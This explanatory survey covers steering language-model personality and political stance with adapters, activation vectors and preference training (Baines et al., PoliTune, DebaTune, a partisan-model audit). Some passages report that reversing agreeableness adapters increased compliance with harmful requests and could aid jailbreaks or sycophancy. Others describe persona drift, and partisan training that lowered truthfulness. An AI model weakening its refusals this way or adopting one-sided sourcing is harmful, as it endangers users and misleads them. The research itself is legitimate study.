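On Llama, all ten adapters moved their own trait in the intended direction, and each moved it more than the other four traits, though those moved too. *Persona Cartography* reports that across the six models, traits change "largely monotonically with scale", meaning that increasing an adapter's scale nearly always gives more of the trait.

That is a weaker claim than proportionality. The original Llama already scores 2 for openness, which leaves only 2 points of room above and 6 below, so an amplifying adapter will reach the end of the scale long before a suppressing one does. *Persona Dosing* (2026), which steers activations and trains no adapter, shows what a developer has to do to get a requested amount of a trait. Its method measures how much of the trait appears at each steering strength on a set of calibration questions, fits a curve to the measurements,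 and reads the required strength off the curve. Across seven traits, the results missed the requested level by an average of 4.7 to 6.2 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, counting only levels the model could reach. An adapter's scaling factor would need the same kind of calibration to produce a requested amount of a trait.

To test addition, Baines and colleagues combined the conscientiousness suppressor with the extraversion amplifier. Each of those two traits ended up close to where its own adapter had put it when used alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Baines and colleagues describe combinations in general as approximately additive.

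*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) reports a follow-up experiment with larger errors. It is an unpublished draft with several experiments unfinished, so its numbers may change. It covers 134 adapters, most for single adjectives, on the small model Qwen3.5 4B. Ten Big Five adapters retrained from Baines and colleagues' constitutions all moved their trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. But the shifts varied greatly in size. The extraversion amplifier moved its trait 64% of the distance available on the judge's scale, while the emotional stability amplifier moved its trait only 10%.

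Mixtures did worse than single adapters. The experimenters combined five trait directions, each built from many adapters, in ten mixtures and compared the behavior with what simple addition predicted. The median error was 53% of the predicted change, about 2.5 times what noise in the judge would produce. Baines and colleagues' pair of adapters was probably a favorable case, or traits may be easier to combine in Llama than in Qwen. With only one published example and one draft, it is hard to conclude more than that two traits can be set roughly independently and five perhaps cannot.

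The follow-up also supports the choice of TRAIT as the questionnaire. On a standard 44-item personality inventory, the original Qwen agreed with almost everything, and the tendency to agree correlated at 0.72 with an adapter's neuroticism score. TRAIT, which uses concrete scenarios, correctly distinguished the adapters that raised a trait from those that lowered it, for all five traits.

### Where exam scores begin to fall

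Personality control isn't worth much if it damages the model's knowledge. Baines and colleagues applied five adapters to Llama at once, one for each trait, at random strengths, and measured its MMLU score. Up to a combined strength of about 2, there was probably little loss. Beyond that, a loss became much more likely, although its size varied with the adapters involved.

With five adapters, that combined limit of 2 allows an average strength of 0.4 each. Running all five at full strength gives a combined strength of 5, far past the point where scores began to worsen. The limit is tight for a developer who wants a complete personality, at least in a model with 8 billion weights.

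The sum of the strengths is also a crude measure of how much the model has changed. Baines and colleagues' adapters are all roughly the same size. If five of them point in unrelated directions in weight space, running each at 0.4 produces a total change of size √5 × 0.4, or about 0.9, while running one at 2 produces a change of size 2, although the strengths sum to 2 in both cases. Some of the adapters pointed in similar directions, which makes the total change larger. That may be partly why accuracy did not fall very predictably.

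At a given adapter strength, larger models' MMLU scores fell much less. If that holds for open-ended tasks too, the adapters should be more useful in larger models, but MMLU is the only ability test that Baines and colleagues ran on those models.

### The control adapter was not neutral

In the sycophancy test, a user raises a mistaken objection to something the model has said, so the model should not apologize. On Llama, the agreeableness amplifier raised the rate of wrongful apologies, but the control adapter raised it almost as much.

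Most of the increase seems to come from the training procedure, whatever trait the constitution names, though without the control all of it would have looked like an effect of agreeableness. The fair comparison for a trait adapter is therefore with the control, not the original model. The same doubt applies to earlier results, such as the sarcastic adapter's 140-point gain on the misaligned constitution. That gain was measured against the original Qwen, so some of it may not be due to sarcasm.

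Baines and colleagues could not explain the effect but found a possible trace of it in the weights. They wrote each adapter's full weight change as a single vector and compared the vectors' directions. Each amplifier pointed away from its suppressor. Along one further direction, all ten adapters lay on the same side of the unmodified model, as one would expect if the procedure added the same component to every adapter. When they tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, the traits disappeared.

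The unpublished follow-up points to the second training stage, in which the model learns from its own self-descriptions and conversations. In the 134 second-stage adapters, a single shared direction accounted for 15% of each adapter's squared size. Adding that direction to the original Qwen made it talk about itself. The share of answers in the first person and in character rose from 0 to 46%, and the model made remarks about a sharp tug in the chest instead of offering practical options. Learning to describe its feelings might well make a model apologize more, but nobody has tested this.

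A shared component also complicates reversing and adding adapters. Write each adapter as c + tᵢ, where c is common to all and tᵢ is specific to the trait. Reversing an amplifier gives −c − t, which differs from a trained suppressor because the suppressor contains +c. Adding five adapters at full strength gives 5c plus five different trait parts. If those parts point in unrelated directions, the common part, which is a side effect, grows from 15% of the squared size of a single adapter to 3.75/(3.75 + 4.25), or about 47%, of the squared size of the sum. This calculation is about weights and doesn't measure behavior, but it gives one reason to expect trouble when a developer combines many adapters from the same pipeline.

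### Refusals and frustration

Lowering agreeableness made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though in everyday use an agreeable person does what others ask. Baines and colleagues define agreeableness to include altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance. In this test, the loss of concern seems to have had a larger effect than the loss of compliance.

Raising agreeableness reduced compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness alone had only small effects on either. Adding the two amplifiers at suitable strengths reduced harmful compliance with little effect on harmless requests. This is the best practical case for adding adapters, because no single adapter achieved both. However, anyone with the same files can also reverse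 the adapters, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters could help with jailbreaks or make a model more sycophantic. They consider the added risk small because people can already fine-tune open-weight models for those purposes.

The frustration experiment used a much larger model, Gemma 3 27B. Soligo and colleagues had found that its answers become increasingly desperate over several turns when it can't solve a problem. In one conversation it wrote "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE" and complained of being tired. Baines and colleagues repeated the setup with impossible problems over eight turns and had a judge rate the frustration in each answer. The neuroticism suppressor clearly reduced frustration, and the amplifier increased it. Reversing either adapter had about the same effect as using the other.

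That is good evidence that reversal can work for behavior that wasn't in the adapter's training data. It is weaker evidence that the model copes better with failure, because the judge rated how frustrated the text was, so a calm wrong answer would score well. The control adapter also changed the frustration scores, so part of any difference from the original Gemma again comes from the procedure.

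### Long conversations and an old vocabulary

A trait also has to last throughout a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* describes persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual character and begins to behave in bizarre or harmful ways. Conversations about the model's own workings and conversations with emotionally vulnerable users often cause it. The study tested a remedy called activation capping, which keeps the model's activations within a fixed range along the direction that corresponds to its assistant character.

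Baines and colleagues compared capping, a system prompt and an adapter as ways to lower Llama's openness in 15-turn conversations. They guessed that openness might reflect a model's willingness to play a role. They ran two sets of ten conversations for each condition. The unmodified model's openness varied a good deal. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but it drifted back to its original level. Capping and the adapter kept it down for all 15 turns, and the adapter's answers were slightly more coherent.

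Nobody in these conversations was trying to break the character, so a prompt can wear off just because a conversation is long. The test does not show that the adapter is stronger than capping, because Baines and colleagues did not match the two for strength. The test was also small, with one trait and twenty conversations per condition.

Baines and colleagues then tried the whole procedure on talkie, a model whose training data contain nothing written after 1929. The procedure failed without changes because the idea of an AI assistant is absent from those data. They rewrote the constitutions in period language, describing the model as "a correspondent of the year 1928" instead of an assistant, and removed modern objects from the prompts. They also dropped the multiple-choice tests, because talkie answered with digits when the scoring program expected letters. Some ideas still did not carry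 over. For example, the model without any adapter recommended thinking calmly of death to a user who had a deadline the next day and asked how to stay composed.

Some adapters clearly worked, but others did not change their target trait, and Talkie's answers were less coherent than a modern model's. When asked how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit, the unmodified model recommended hunting and fishing as a cure for gambling. With the conscientiousness suppressor at a strength of 1.5, the answer became a long complaint about being irritated by distraction and wanting to be left alone. At a strength of 2, the whole answer was "by not going back," which could reflect either low conscientiousness or a declining ability to produce text.

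Baines and colleagues also tested how much an adapter relies on the assistant training that came before it. They averaged the weights of the raw Llama, which only continues text, with those of the finished assistant. The adapters still worked when the assistant made up only a quarter of the blend. Below that, the scores got worse, but perhaps only because the model had stopped answering questionnaires properly.

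### Turning adapters into activation vectors

Developers can also add and subtract activation vectors. *PERSONA* (2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits on Llama 3 8B and came close to supervised fine-tuning, scoring 9.69 to fine-tuning's 9.87 on agreeableness and 9.26 to its 9.23 on conscientiousness. But a simple prompt scored 9.72 and 9.24, so the benchmark is too easy to show a difference between the methods. Combining several behaviors is harder for activation steering, and adapters may help there.

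Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from trained adapters and compute activation vectors from them. Suppose a developer turns an adapter's strength s up slightly from zero. The activations at a given layer shift a little in some direction. That direction is the derivative of the activations with respect to s, and Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one fixed vector per adapter:

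$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + \sum_k s_k v_k, \qquad v_k = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{\partial h(x,s)}{\partial s_k}\Big|_{s=0}$$

Here h(x, s) stands for the activations on prompt x with the adapters at strengths s. The approximation replaces a curve with its tangent, so it becomes less accurate as the strengths grow and the true response bends. Another source of error is that the right direction differs from prompt to prompt. To reduce both errors, Kunda and colleagues added small trained corrections that act only when two or more adapters are on, and tuned the size of these corrections to make the response closer to linear.

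The researchers tested three styles: explaining everything through an overblown analogy, formatting every answer as bullet points, and writing in exaggerated archaic language. They trained rank-8 adapters on about 10,000 examples of each style, then ran every on-off combination of the three on 100 prompts. They checked for each style with classifiers that were almost perfectly accurate on test data. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed a requested style.

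| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters added in the weights | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| Vectors from the adapters, one layer | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| Vectors with corrections, one layer | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Vectors with corrections, all layers | 81.2 | 35.4 | 34.3 |
| Best earlier activation method for that model, one layer | 25.4 | 39.2 | 31.3 |

Simply adding the adapters together preserved most of the requested styles. Each style is requested in four of the eight combinations: by itself, in two pairs, and with both of the others. Kunda and colleagues report only how often a style appeared on average across those four, which was 78.2% for the three models. Even if every style had appeared in all answers when requested alone, the average for the other three combinations would still have to be about 71%. However, an answer that showed one requested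 style but missed another could still count towards these averages.

The converted vectors lost much more. Their overall average with corrections was 46.4% at one layer, against 30.3% for the best earlier method, but nearly all of that lead came from Qwen. On Gemma, the summed adapters produced analogies in 62.3% of the answers that should have had them, and the vectors in 0.5%. A vector adds the same shift whatever the prompt, while an adapter's effect depends on the input. This may be why the vectors failed on analogies, which have to fit the question, whereas bullet points are much the same on any subject.

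### From traits to stances

A stance depends on the question even more than an analogy does. A model with a left-leaning adapter has to support rent caps and oppose a cut in the top rate of tax. A trait score is an average over many situations, so an extraversion adapter succeeds if the model is livelier on the whole. It can fail to change the answers to a tenth of the questions without anyone noticing, but those could be the questions that matter for an adapter meant to make the model take a side.

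Baines and colleagues use personas to explain recurring differences in behavior, including the stances a model takes on open questions. But the results here concern traits, exam questions, apologies and refusals, and the agreeableness result gives reason not to infer one kind of behavior from another. An agreeable model might favor rent caps out of concern for tenants, or agree with whichever view the user holds, and its trait score would be the same in either case.

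The arithmetic also has no clear meaning for a stance. An extraversion adapter at half strength should give a moderately talkative model. An adapter that supports rent caps, at half strength, could give milder support, support in half of the answers, or support for a weaker cap. Reversing it could make the model argue against caps or only stop arguing for them. These outcomes would get similar scores on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", even though a reader would find the answers very different.

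On a complex question, there may be no opposite for a reversed adapter to produce. A good answer needs something closer to a habit of qualifying claims, and a side experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that this habit is easy to damage. They looked for the traits that best describe Llama, without starting from human psychology, by applying 72 forced-choice questions to 2,500 conversations. They found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. When they trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, both adapters lowered epistemic caution.

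## Adapters trained to take a political side

Making a model left-wing or right-wing, unlike making it talkative, requires an adapter to change the model's conclusions on many separate questions. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) gave an early demonstration that this takes little data and hardware. They trained separate low-rank adapters for the American left and right on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using one graphics card and a few thousand examples for each version.

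### From social media posts to preference pairs

Agiza and colleagues took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience. They took left-leaning posts from a research collection of Reddit comments, keeping only the forums classed as Democratic. Many posts were useless for training, so they used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to grade each one from 0 to 3. A grade of 0 meant the post had no political content, 1 that it came from the opposing side, 2 that it could be used to express the intended side's views, and 3 that it expressed them strongly.

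For each remaining post, the 70B model then wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for SFT. But the posts were often badly argued, so Agiza and colleagues also had the 70B model write two new answers to each instruction, one in line with the intended ideology and one as a supporter of the other party. They prompted it to give the opposing answer a similar length and similar points of argument. The DPO sets made from these pairs were smaller, with 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples.

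In one right-leaning pair, the prompt is a request for an analysis of President Biden's policies. The two answers open almost identically, but the preferred one describes "a multitude of devastating consequences" and the rejected one "a multitude of positive consequences".

The adapters had rank 16 and an α of 32, and the DPO loss used a β of 0.1. During training, Agiza and colleagues repeatedly gave the models the Political Compass Test and a handful of blunt prompts, such as a request for an opinion of Donald Trump. GPT-4 graded the answers to the blunt prompts from 0 (left) to 20 (right), with 10 as neutral. The results appear only in charts, where the right-trained Llama's grades ended close to 20 and the left-trained version's grades fell. Both models also moved towards the intended side on the Political Compass. Training on plain posts without instructions worked much less well.

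DPO also made the answers longer and better organized than SFT on the posts had. The rough style was a defect in *PoliTune*, but it was the goal in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), which trained an adapter on Reddit comments and replies so that Llama 2 7B would imitate partisan commenters.

*PoliTune* has no adapter trained on neutral text for comparison. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning shifts Political Compass scores significantly, but that politically rich training data did not shift them differently from neutral data. A general effect of training can't alone explain *PoliTune*'s results, because its left and right versions moved in opposite directions. It could still have added to the shift on one side and subtracted from it on the other, so the size of each shift is uncertain.

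The two sides' data also differ in more than politics, because Truth Social users and Reddit users discuss different things in different ways. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) controls for subject by training on 52,304 political articles matched between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its adapters have the same rank and α as *PoliTune*'s.

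### What the average hides

Adapters can change a model's answers in very different ways and still produce the same shift on the Political Compass. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's weights, under which moving from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement shifts the score by 1.11 points on average, or 0.37 points per step if the four options are evenly spaced. An adapter that moved a model one step to the right on all 18 economic statements would shift its score by 18 × 0.37, or about 6.7 points. An adapter that moved the model from the far-left answer to the far-right one on six statements, but left its other twelve answers unchanged, would produce the same shift.

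The test has too few statements on most subjects to show the difference. Röttger and colleagues count 14 on the economy, but 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. Agiza and colleagues did not break their results down by subject, although other researchers have since run topic-by-topic tests on models trained on the *PoliTune* data.

GPT-4's grades have a different weakness. A question about Trump or the Republican Party mostly tests which party the model favors, and a model can learn to favor a party without learning its position on tariffs. *PoliTune* includes sample answers in which a model's political label didn't match its policy position. Mistral trained on the left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian who believes in the rule of law, and ended with the stray words "can't afford it". Asked about public education, the same version gave the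 conventional left-wing answer that it is a fundamental right for all children. The right-trained version called public education "a joke".

### Training a model to argue either side

*PoliTune* sets a model's political side during training. In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead wanted one model that could argue whichever side the user asked for. Chat models of the time were bad at this. For example, when a user asked Vicuna 7B, an early open chatbot, to argue against mandatory organ donation and mentioned religious concerns, it still argued that donation was good.

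Li and colleagues' method, DebaTune, starts from 710 debate topics that they edited so that each could be supported or opposed. They kept 80 topics for testing and trained on 630. GPT-3.5 wrote three short arguments for each side of every topic. Two copies of GPT-3.5 then debated each argument for two rounds, one defending it and the other attacking. The defender then wrote a final statement that took account of the objections. The training topics gave 630 × 2 × 3 = 3,780 examples, each pairing a topic, a side and an argument with the final statement. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

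In DebaTune, Li and colleagues test whether training a model to take sides carries over to new topics. Their experiment is not evidence about adapters, because they don't mention adapters or give a rank, and their settings are typical of full fine-tuning.

To measure what they call controllability, they showed GPT-4 a topic and an answer without saying which side the model had been asked to take. GPT-4 estimated the percentages of arguments supporting and opposing the topic. An answer counted as good if it stuck to the requested side, ideally with 100% of its arguments there. The score is the share of good answers, averaged over requests to support and requests to oppose. The results below are for the 80 unseen topics, with 480 answers per model.

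| Model | Asked to support | Asked to oppose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebaTune 7B | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
| Trained on the same topics without debate | 0.946 | 0.813 | 0.879 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.938 | 0.883 | 0.910 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.900 | 0.796 | 0.848 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.196 | 0.429 | 0.313 |

Vicuna had more trouble opposing a topic than supporting it, and training on debates removed that gap. The model trained on GPT-3.5's answers without a debate had a slightly wider gap than Vicuna (0.133 compared with 0.104), so the improvement in opposing topics comes largely from examples in which the writer had already faced the other side's objections. Llama 2 Chat mostly refused or took a middle position.

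Human readers checked 100 answers from DebaTune and 100 from Vicuna, including every answer that GPT-4 had marked as bad (about 15 for DebaTune and 73 for Vicuna, based on the scores above). The readers judged 11 of DebaTune's answers and 53 of Vicuna's to be bad. GPT-4 was therefore somewhat too strict, but by about the same proportion for both models, so the comparison holds.

A model can score high on controllability without arguing well. Alpaca, a weak early chatbot, outscored Vicuna mainly because it tended to repeat the argument in the prompt and add little. The measure also penalizes concessions. An honest answer supporting rent caps might include the point that caps can discourage building before arguing that tenants' security matters more, and GPT-4 would count that point against it. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers for quality, including accuracy, and DebaTune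 won easily, but GPT-4 had no reference answers and relied on its own knowledge.

### An audit of partisan models

Two of *PoliTune*'s authors later studied the drawbacks of partisan training with a third researcher. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) tests seven models in nine set-ups, which it counts as nine models, each with a left-wing and a right-wing version. In seven of the set-ups, a system prompt told the model to act as a politically left-wing or right-wing person. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1. The other two set-ups were versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned with *PoliTune*'s data and DPO method. That method uses low-rank adapters, but the audit does not specify whether these versions did.

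Korver and colleagues drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a speaker in a legitimate discussion must be sincere, respect shared norms and tell the truth. They turned these requirements into measures of effectiveness, fairness and truthfulness, and added a fourth measure, persuasiveness.

Effectiveness is how far a model moves to the intended side without losing its ability to reason. Korver and colleagues measured a model's political position with the Political Compass and with blunt questions like *PoliTune*'s. Three large commercial models graded the answers to those questions. They tested reasoning with the two logic sections of MMLU, a set of exam questions. The position scores appear only in charts, which show that both methods moved the models in the intended direction.

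The audit concludes that fine-tuning was more effective than role-play, but this holds only for right-wing targets. The original models started slightly left of center, and the role-playing versions stayed further left than the fine-tuned ones whichever side they were assigned. Role-play therefore went further in the intended direction when the target was left-wing. Fine-tuning seems to overwrite the original lean, while a prompt adds to it.

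### Treatment of opponents

Fairness has two parts in the audit. In one, the models complete a sentence about an ordinary person, such as a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami who lives with her grandmother. There are 40 such profiles, each in a liberal and a conservative version that are otherwise identical. The sentiment score for a group is

$$S = 10P - 10N$$

where P is the share of positive completions and N the share of negative ones. If 60% of the completions about conservatives are positive and 10% negative, S is 5. If the figures for liberals are 40% and 20%, S is 2, and the gap is 3 points in favor of conservatives. One answer in 40 that changes from neutral to positive moves a score by 0.25.

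In the other part, the models complete sentences about famous politicians. Language models then grade the completions from 0 to 10 for anger and for toxicity, meaning insults and a lack of empathy. These grades correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.47 for anger and 0.51 for toxicity). The table gives the gaps for the two models that Korver and colleagues aligned by both methods. A negative number means the model favored liberals, and a positive number means it favored conservatives.

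| Gap and target side | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, role-play | Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, left | −0.50 | −1.62 | −1.25 | −3.25 |
| Sentiment, right | +1.00 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +2.50 |
| Anger, left | −2.74 | −4.20 | −1.07 | −0.99 |
| Anger, right | −0.27 | +0.17 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Toxicity, left | −2.41 | −4.04 | −0.73 | −0.97 |
| Toxicity, right | 0.00 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.13 |

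Fine-tuned models treated ordinary people of the other party more evenly than role-playing models did in all four comparisons. The left-trained Llama had a gap of −0.50, the same as the original Llama. Korver and colleagues again report an advantage for fine-tuning on anger and toxicity towards politicians, but the table clearly supports this only for Llama. The differences for Mistral are small, and some favor fine-tuning while others favor role-playing.

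A likely reason for the advantage is that the role-play prompt asks for a partisan person, and the internet text in models' training data contains many partisans insulting each other. By contrast, the *PoliTune* pairs mostly show a model stating political opinions in complete sentences. A prompt that asked for a courteous conservative might close much of the gap, but the audit tested only one wording of the prompt.

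Korver and colleagues also report that larger models were less fair, but their results are mixed. Gemma and GPT-4.1 had the largest sentiment gaps on the right, at +3.25 and +3.38. On the left, the small role-playing Mistral had the same gap as GPT-4.1, at −3.25. The role-playing Llama, also one of the smaller models, had the largest anger gap.

### Losses in logic and factual accuracy

Fine-tuning lowered scores on the logic questions by uneven amounts. Llama fell from 61.1% to 60.9% after right-wing training and to 51.2% after left-wing training. Mistral fell from 50.6% to 26.6% after right-wing training and to 45.0% after left-wing training. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

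Korver and colleagues suspect that poor training data lowered the scores. The data can't be the whole explanation, because the same right-leaning set that sharply lowered Mistral's score barely changed Llama's. Mistral may have lost the ability to reason or stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The audit also gives no logic scores for the role-playing versions, so its claim that fine-tuned models reason worse than role-playing ones rests on a comparison with the original models.

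The audit measures truthfulness with questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Korver and colleagues chose 90 questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as stereotypes, religion and conspiracies, and 169 on general political knowledge, such as law and economics. One question is which country Barack Obama was born in. A program compared each answer with lists of acceptable and unacceptable answers and labeled it by the closest match. This method is rough, because an answer that states the right fact after a partisan tirade may most closely match an unacceptable answer.

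These results also appear only in charts. Right-wing role-play lowered accuracy on the sensitive questions, especially those about religion and conspiracies. Fine-tuning generally lowered accuracy more than role-play did, and the right-trained Mistral had the largest drop. But on sensitive questions, the left-trained versions were more accurate than the models role-playing as left-wing.

The audit's summary presents this as a trade-off between stronger alignment and truthfulness. The correlations behind that claim, which run from −0.51 to −0.60, are between accuracy on sensitive questions and a model's position on a left-to-right scale, where strongly left-wing models score lowest. Accuracy therefore tended to fall as models moved to the right, not as they became more partisan in either direction, and Korver and colleagues interpret the correlations this way in their detailed findings. For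 general political knowledge, the correlations were close to zero.

The pattern has at least two possible explanations. The Truth Social posts may have contained more false claims, and nobody checked either data set for accuracy before training. But role-playing models were not trained on such data, and they also got worse when given a right-wing role. A model told to act as a right-wing person may imitate the beliefs it associates with such a person, including conspiracy theories. TruthfulQA may also contain more misconceptions associated with the right than with the left.

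DebaTune, which trains models to argue both sides, did no such damage. Vicuna's score rose from 50.3% to 50.9% on the full TruthfulQA and from 50.8% to 51.1% on MMLU. WizardLM, another early chatbot, gained almost 2 points on TruthfulQA, and its MMLU score stayed about the same. The base models and training methods differ from the audit's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the losses come more from one-sided or careless data than from political argument itself.

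### Arguments that change minds

To measure persuasiveness, Korver and colleagues recruited 192 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a model's argument for or against it, and rated their agreement again. The statements concerned federal regulation of abortion, universal healthcare and a federal carbon tax. Participants also rated how persuasive they found the text, setting aside their own views.

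These persuasiveness ratings had essentially no correlation with the actual change in opinion (−0.02). Opinion change correlated with how angry and how toxic a model was about politicians (0.64 for each), while the ratings correlated with accuracy on sensitive questions (0.51). Readers seem to have rated arguments from the more accurate models as more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after reading arguments from the angrier ones.

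The sample was small, with 192 people reading three arguments each, or about 32 readings for each of the eighteen versions. The anger scores also come from the sentences about politicians, not the arguments participants read, so something other than anger may have persuaded them.

In the audit, the most biased left-wing models had the most lopsided effects, moving Democrats much more than Republicans. Democrats also received the arguments of the right-wing Qwen and Phi-4 better than Republicans did, and those two models had shown no bias towards conservatives in the sentences about ordinary people. A model that hardly sounds partisan may be more useful for persuading people on the other side, but a campaign that selected its adapter by Political Compass score would choose a different one.

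### A reliable side and a poor argument

An adapter can make a model reliably take a political side without improving the knowledge it needs to argue for that side well. Arguing well for a carbon tax, for example, requires knowing how much such taxes have reduced emissions, who ends up paying, and what happens to the revenue. *PoliTune* includes sample answers that show the result. One Political Compass statement is that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment. Llama trained on the social media posts strongly agreed because "unemployment is a sign of a bad economy", which is a reason to disagree, but the questionnaire records only that it strongly agreed.

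The DPO version also strongly agreed, in a long sentence about stagnant wages, the cost of living and a more equitable economy. It reads much better but doesn't address whether fighting inflation reduces employment, the factual question underlying the statement. The egalitarian vocabulary suggests that this was the left-trained adapter, although putting inflation first is usually a position of the right. If so, the adapter had learned the left's vocabulary more thoroughly than its views on monetary policy.

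The training explains much of this. The DPO loss uses the probabilities of two answers and has no term for whether either is true. The answers in each *PoliTune* pair are similar in length and make similar points, so they differ most consistently in their verdicts. This is good experimental design for steering because it isolates the political side, but it doesn't reward the model for choosing better evidence. That may be tolerable on a question like abortion, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree, but it is a much bigger problem on the effects of a tax, where a confident verdict in either direction can be wrong.

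Some pairs go further and train the model against cross-checking its sources. In one right-leaning pair, the instruction is a question about how the model ensures that its sources are credible. In the preferred answer, the model relies on think tanks that share its values, along with Fox News and Breitbart. In the rejected answer, it cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Some of the newspapers it names are ones that American conservatives distrust, so the pair is partly about politics, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the part about cross-checking. Nobody has measured how much such pairs contributed to the losses on TruthfulQA.

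A model given a partisan identity can also respond to an argument based on that identity instead of judging the argument itself. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), six open-weight models rated how likely they were to support real media messages. Their ratings became more polarized when the prompt included a left-wing or right-wing persona, particularly for messages that used persuasion techniques. The experiment used prompts rather than adapters, but an adapter trained to agree with one party's claims could plausibly have the same effect.

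### Representing a party faithfully

Partisan adapters also have legitimate uses. A voter may want to know what a party would say about a new question, and a general chatbot often can't tell them. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT whether the state should do more to promote equal educational opportunities, and had it answer as each of four Swiss parties. It said yes for all four in nearly the same words, although the right-wing SVP does not hold that view.

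Stammbach and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter on Llama 3 8B using data from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Smartvote asks people running for parliament to answer policy questions and lets them add comments explaining their answers. The training set contained about 100,000 of these comments on some 200 questions, and was much better data than social media posts. A single adapter covers every party because the prompt names the party and the language.

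In each training pair, the preferred answer is a comment by a member of the named party. The rejected one is a comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate from another party. Both are sincere statements by real politicians. The researchers tried DPO and found the results unsatisfactory in early tests, so they used a related method called ORPO, whose loss for a question x is

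$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the preferred comment, y_l is the rejected one, p is the probability under the model being trained, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred comment, which again counters likelihood displacement.

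With this adapter, the model answered the education question for the SVP by saying that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. For the center-right FDP, it replied that schools are the responsibility of the cantons. Across all questions, the overlap in vocabulary between different parties' answers was 0.24, about half of ChatGPT's. (The measure is the number of words that two answers share, divided by the number of different words in both together.)

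Stammbach and colleagues also used MAUVE, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones. The ORPO adapter scored 0.64 and an SFT adapter 0.38. ChatGPT scored 0.24 without examples in its prompt and 0.49 with a few, so adding examples closed more than half of its gap with the ORPO adapter and put it ahead of the SFT adapter. A model can also raise its MAUVE score by writing like a Swiss candidate, whether or not it gets the party's position right.

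Human judgments are better evidence on that point. Annotators preferred the ORPO adapter's answer in about 60% of comparisons with other models. Stammbach and colleagues then sorted the clear decisions by reason. The adapter won 60% of the 35 cases decided on accuracy, but only 44% of the 27 decided on nuance. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but it fits the sample answers, which are often a single sentence because the adapter learned to write short comments as candidates do. One sentence leaves out the conditions and exceptions in a party's view on a complex topic.

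Stammbach and colleagues suggest generating an answer for every party and having GPT-4o summarize them for voters who want more than one party's view. They tried this on the education question and judged the overview more balanced and accurate than one built from answers by models without the training. The method needs an adapter that states each position as its holders would, and a country whose politicians have written down their reasons. The audit tests only a left and a right modeled on the two American parties, while other researchers have trained adapters for five ideologies.

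## Topics on which a trained stance does not hold

A model can score well to the right of center on the Political Compass and still give left-wing answers to many of its statements. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2026) argued with 12 open-weight models about each of the test's economic statements. They had first trained three of the models on the right-wing preference pairs from *PoliTune*. They wanted to know which positions a model keeps when argued with, and whether those positions are also harder to change through training.

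An earlier version of the study, *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?* (2025), shows why a single answer isn't enough to establish a model's stance. Kabir and colleagues told each model to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person, then asked GPT-4o whether the writer was sincere or pretending. GPT-4o detected the pretense in only 9% of cases when left-leaning models played a right-wing person, and in 12% when right-leaning models played a left-wing one.

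### Three wordings of one statement

Kabir and colleagues used 19 economic statements, one more than Debevc and colleagues count. Agreeing with nine of them moves the test score to the right, and agreeing with the other ten moves it to the left. If a is +1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing, and b is +1 for a right-wing statement and −1 for a left-wing one, the side the model takes is

$$s = a \times b$$

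where +1 is right and −1 is left. (The formula printed in the 2025 version gives the wrong side for left-wing statements, unless its symbol for the model's opinion already stands for left or right.)

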